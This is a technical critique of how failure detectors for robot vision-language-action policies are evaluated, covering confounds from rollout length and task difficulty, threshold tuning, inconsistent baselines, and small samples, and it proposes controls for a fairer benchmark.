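On LIBERO-Plus with X-VLA, STAC resembles detector A and LLMD resembles detector E. In tests by Seligmann and colleagues, STAC had the higher area under the precision-recall curve (1.00 versus 0.87), but LLMD had the better AUCPDT (0.20 versus 0.31, where lower is better). STAC led on the first metric and LLMD on the second in all four task suites.

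The ranking reverses in a more troubling way in the Pretzel results from Römer and colleagues. RND-OE had a higher balanced accuracy than PCA-kmeans (0.72 to 0.65) but a lower TWA (0.55 to 0.64). PCA-kmeans led on TWA because it raised alarms almost immediately, in every failure but also in seven out of ten successes.

### Rollout length

Summing a failure score over a rollout can give a perfect ROC-AUC even if the score contains no information about the attempt. For example, if successes end at step 50 and failures run to a timeout at step 100, a score that equals 1 at every step, whatever the robot does, adds up to 50 for each success and 100 for each failure.

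Scoring only the first quarter of each rollout does not help if that quarter depends on the rollout's own length. The totals are then about 12 for successes and 25 for failures, and the ROC-AUC is still 1. Stopping every rollout at the same step, such as step 25, gives equal totals and the correct ROC-AUC of 0.5.

In the tests by Römer and colleagues, failure scores summed from the start of each run worked much better on tasks where failures lasted far longer than successes, as would a score that only measured elapsed time.

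The ROC-AUC results in *SAFE* are protected against differences in rollout length. On LIBERO, Gu and colleagues cut all rollouts of a task to the length of the shortest one. In SimplerEnv and on the real Franka arm, all rollouts of a task already have the same length.

Because of the cut, the LIBERO figures measure early detection more than their description as whole-rollout scores suggests. If the quickest success takes 30 steps, a mistake at step 40 comes too late to affect the score. The paper describes the cut only for ROC-AUC, so its curves of balanced accuracy against detection time may still depend on rollout length. The *SAFE* code repository links to recorded rollouts from two real robots, but checking the LIBERO curves requires running the policies again.

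Differences in episode length are more likely to have biased ActProbe's results for the first quarter of each episode, because Huang and colleagues don't mention cutting episodes to a common length and their network takes elapsed time as an input.

An ablation in the same paper fits this concern. Huang and colleagues normally label every step of a failed rollout as 1. In one variant they used a label that rises steadily over the rollout, which directly teaches the network to raise its score with time. ROC-AUC on unseen tasks, in percent, was:

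| Policy and benchmark | First quarter, constant / rising label | First half, constant / rising label | Whole rollout, constant / rising label |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₀, LIBERO-10 | 74.7 / 74.7 | 80.0 / 82.6 | 87.9 / 91.1 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 73.0 / 73.5 | 81.2 / 89.6 | 99.1 / 99.7 |
| GR00T, RoboCasa | 73.3 / 77.3 | 84.7 / 90.9 | 98.7 / 99.3 |

The rising label helped most over the first half of the rollout. This may be because the early steps of a failed rollout are often normal, so labeling them 1 is misleading. The table doesn't show how much of the gain came from this and how much came from counting steps. Rollout length does not explain all of ActProbe's lead, though, because ActProbe also narrowly beat SAFE-MLP when Zhu and colleagues compared detectors at fixed steps.

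### Task difficulty

A detector can also get a higher ROC-AUC by identifying which task the robot is attempting. *SAFE* reports that π₀ succeeded in 77, 50, 80 and 40 percent of rollouts on the four SimplerEnv tasks for the Google robot, with 100 rollouts per task. A score equal to the current task's failure rate cannot separate successes from failures within a task, but its ROC-AUC over all 400 rollouts would be 0.69. For the four WidowX tasks, where the success rates were 44, 88, 79 and 43 percent, it would be 0.73.

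These values are about as high as the action-based scores' values on seen SimplerEnv tasks, which ranged from 0.58 to 0.69. The comparison is rough because each split in *SAFE* has three seen tasks per robot, not four. But a probe trained on failed rollouts can learn which tasks are hard from embeddings that identify the task, whereas an untrained variance score can't. Pooling seen tasks therefore favours trained embedding-based scores. Pooling does not affect the unseen SimplerEnv results, because each robot has only one unseen task.

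Task difficulty may also explain some very early alarms. On LIBERO with π₀-FAST, SAFE-MLP flagged 40 percent of the failures after the first time step, when the robot had hardly moved. Gu and colleagues present this as forecasting. They could be right if the starting position makes failure likely, but the probe may only have detected a difficult task. Computing ROC-AUC within each task and then averaging would distinguish between these explanations.

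### Thresholds and windows

Researchers often compare detectors at the same target false-alarm rate, but the actual rates can differ widely. In the tests by Römer and colleagues, the target averaged about 5 percent for every score. The actual rate was 16 percent for logpZO, 44 percent for ACE and 76 percent for PCA-kmeans. ACE caught 92 percent of failures and logpZO caught 55 percent, but part of that gap comes from ACE raising more alarms overall.

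The two methods can be roughly compared at equal false-alarm rates. Flagging a random third of the rollouts that logpZO leaves unflagged would raise its false-alarm rate to 44 percent, the same as ACE's, and it would then catch 70 percent of failures. ACE catches far more than that. Randomly discarding ACE's alarms until its false-alarm rate fell to logpZO's 16 percent would leave it catching only 33 percent of failures, fewer than logpZO. In both cases, adjusting the threshold should work better than these random changes. So ACE probably leads if many false alarms are acceptable, but the published averages don't show which method leads if few are.

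The type of threshold matters too. When Xu and colleagues gave STAC a time-varying threshold, its weighted accuracy doubled on ordinary Square rollouts but fell on ordinary Can rollouts. Using one threshold type for all scores can therefore favor some scores over others. Choosing the best type for each score can also bias the comparison if researchers make that choice using the test rollouts.

Römer and colleagues did the latter, choosing both window and threshold type by average TWA. Tuning each score separately made sense because the best window varied a lot between scores and threshold types, so a shared window would have favoured some scores by accident. But when the best of many settings is chosen, its result is likely to be partly luck. If ten settings were equally good and their measured averages varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best would look about 0.03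 better than it is, which matches ACE's lead over logpZO in TWA. The real inflation is probably smaller, because the settings share rollouts, and it affects every score to some extent.

Their choice of window lengths for the combined detector also seems inconsistent with their criticism of running totals. Both windows are longer than any PushChair rollout, so both scores are running totals on PushChair, the task that gives the combination its lead. The average alarm came around step 6, though, so elapsed time is unlikely to be the main explanation for that lead.

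Choosing the window on four tasks and testing it on the fifth would remove most of this problem, if repeated so that each task is the test task once. Other researchers could do this without new experiments because Römer and colleagues have published their code and data.

### What the name of a baseline stands for

The logpZO score changes so much between studies that its results do not describe a single method:

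| Study | What logpZO models | How the score works | Failed rollouts used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Image features and robot state | Size of the noise after one step | No |
| *SAFE* | Last-layer embeddings of a VLA | Difference between a model of successes and a model of failures | Yes |
| Römer and colleagues | Observation embeddings | Size of the noise after following the whole flow, summed over 15 steps | No |
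| Huang and colleagues | Action sequences | Log-probability under a separate model for each task | Not stated |
| Seligmann and colleagues | Last-layer features with fixed starting noise | The same kind of density model on new features | No |

The ActProbe version is the furthest from the original. Huang and colleagues write that it follows the original formulation, but elsewhere they describe logpZO as applying a density to "a learned embedding rather than to raw actions", which contradicts their own baseline. They also fit a separate model for each task, so it is unclear what they used on unseen tasks, where a detector should have no rollouts to fit. Either way, their logpZO results don't test the density of observations or embeddings.

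STAC's name and formula stayed the same, but the number of samples per step fell from 256 or 32 in the original study to ten in *SAFE* and one in STAC-Single.

The obstacle example from the original STAC study shows why this matters. A policy passes an obstacle on the left or the right with equal probability, and its plan does not change between steps. If p is the share of old samples that go left and q the share of new ones, the STAC score is 2(p − q)². With unlimited samples it would be 0. When the policy settles on one side, the score is 0.5. With few samples, chance alone can produce a score that high:

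| Samples in each batch | Average score with no change of plan | Chance of a score of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.004 | Practically zero |
| 32 | 0.03 | Less than 0.01% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 4% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% |

In this example, STAC still works as Agia and colleagues intended with 32 samples, but one sample isn't enough to distinguish a change of plan from a policy that could still choose either option.

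More samples did not always help. On seen tasks in *SAFE*, STAC-Single beat the ten-sample version with all three policies, and on π₀ it led by 22 points. The reason may be the kernel, whose width Gu and colleagues set to 1 for every policy. If the distances between sampled chunks are much larger than that, any two different chunks count as completely dissimilar, and the ten-sample score stays near 0.2 whatever the policy does. The low STAC scores on π₀ could therefore reflect an unsuitable kernel width as much as a weakness of plan consistency as a failure score.

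Leaving out a baseline can also matter. In an ablation on π₀.₅ by Huang and colleagues, their reproduction of FIPER had a first-quarter ROC-AUC of 71.0 on unseen tasks, compared with 72.1 for ActProbe. FIPER came close without learning from failures, but they left it out of the main comparison because it needs repeated sampling.

### Supervision, tuning and authorship

The effect of reading embeddings rather than actions is hard to isolate because the detectors in *SAFE* had unequal supervision and only ActProbe received extra inputs. None of the main studies compares otherwise similar embedding-based and action-based detectors, each trained both with and without failed rollouts.

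Some methods were also tuned more than others. On LIBERO with π₀-FAST, Gu and colleagues tried 72 configurations of each SAFE probe, 36 of the cosine distance, six of RND and two of STAC. Some imbalance is natural because trained networks have more settings to choose, but they kept STAC's kernel width fixed when they could have tuned it too.

The imbalance can also disadvantage *SAFE*. Huang and colleagues trained its probes with the original study's default settings on policies and benchmarks that study had not covered, where those settings may not work as well. In *SAFE*, the best learning rate for SAFE-MLP was 0.00003 on LIBERO with π₀ and 0.0003 on SimplerEnv.

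Selection can bias even the results on unseen tasks. During development, Huang and colleagues tested larger sets of input signals and found that the extra signals often hurt results on unseen tasks. They write that this led them to the compact final design. Because they chose the inputs after seeing those results, the published figures are probably somewhat optimistic, even though the detector never trained on the unseen tasks.

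In all six main studies, the authors concluded in favour of their own detector. This can happen without bad faith, because people understand their own method best and usually keep working on it until it performs well. Comparisons between two baselines in a third group's paper are less affected, because that group has no stake in which one ranks higher, but it may set up both badly. ActProbe beat the SAFE probes in one such comparison and lost to them in another.

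### How much 20 rollouts can show

A detector that is right in 16 of 20 rollouts has an accuracy of 80 percent, but the exact 95 percent confidence interval runs from 56 to 94 percent. Rates calculated separately for failures and successes are even less certain. In the Pretzel test by Römer and colleagues, ACE caught all ten failures (interval 69 to 100 percent) and STAC caught about seven (35 to 93 percent).

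Since both detectors ran on the same rollouts, a better test uses only the failures that one caught and the other missed. If ACE caught three that STAC missed and STAC caught none that ACE missed, a result at least this lopsided would occur by chance one time in four. It would take at least six disagreements, all in the same direction, to bring that probability below 5 percent.

The humanoid test of ActProbe is close to that limit. ActProbe was correct in 11 of 24 trials and SAFE-MLP in five. If ActProbe was also correct in the five trials that SAFE-MLP got right, the probability of such a difference by chance is 3 percent. If SAFE-MLP was correct in one trial that ActProbe got wrong, the probability is 7 percent. Huang and colleagues do not report results for each trial, so readers can't tell which applies.

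A study needs roughly 125 failed and 125 successful rollouts to measure a balanced accuracy of 80 percent to within five points either way. That margin covers only uncertainty about new rollouts of the same tasks. Uncertainty about new tasks depends on how many tasks the study holds out, and LIBERO-10 has only ten in total.

### Controls for a decisive benchmark

A benchmark that could settle the order of the two families would need the following controls:

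1. **Shared recordings.** Every detector runs on the same rollouts, and the researchers publish the score at every step. Other groups could then apply new metrics and thresholds without running the robot again.
2. **Equal time.** Each rollout continues to the timeout even after a success, as in the real-robot tests in *SAFE*. The benchmark compares scores at fixed steps and reports alarms after a success separately, because few demonstrations show a policy what to do once it has finished.
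3. **Trivial baselines.** One baseline knows only the elapsed time, one knows only the task, and one sees only the first image. A detector that can't beat all three has not shown that it monitors the attempt.
4. **Both outcomes in every condition.** Ordinary and changed scenes each include many successes and many failures, so that recognising a changed scene is not enough to predict the outcome.
5. **Matched supervision.** Embedding-based and action-based scores each appear in a version that uses only successes and a version that also uses failures. The trained versions use the same rollouts, labels and type of network, and either all of them receive the task description or none does.
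6. **Separate tuning tasks.** Researchers choose windows, thresholds, kernel widths and input signals on tasks that play no part in the final test, with a similar tuning budget for each score. The original authors check the settings of their own method.
7. **Matched false alarms.** The main table gives detection rates at actual false-alarm rates of, for example, 5, 10 and 20 percent.
8. **Annotated mistakes.** Two people who have not seen the scores mark when each failure became likely and when it became irreversible. Gu and colleagues found such moments hard to define for a robot that keeps retrying a grasp, so the benchmark should also report how far the two annotators disagree.
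9. **Uncertainty over tasks.** Each task takes a turn as the unseen one, and confidence intervals come from resampling whole tasks as well as rollouts. Different random seeds on the same recordings are no substitute.
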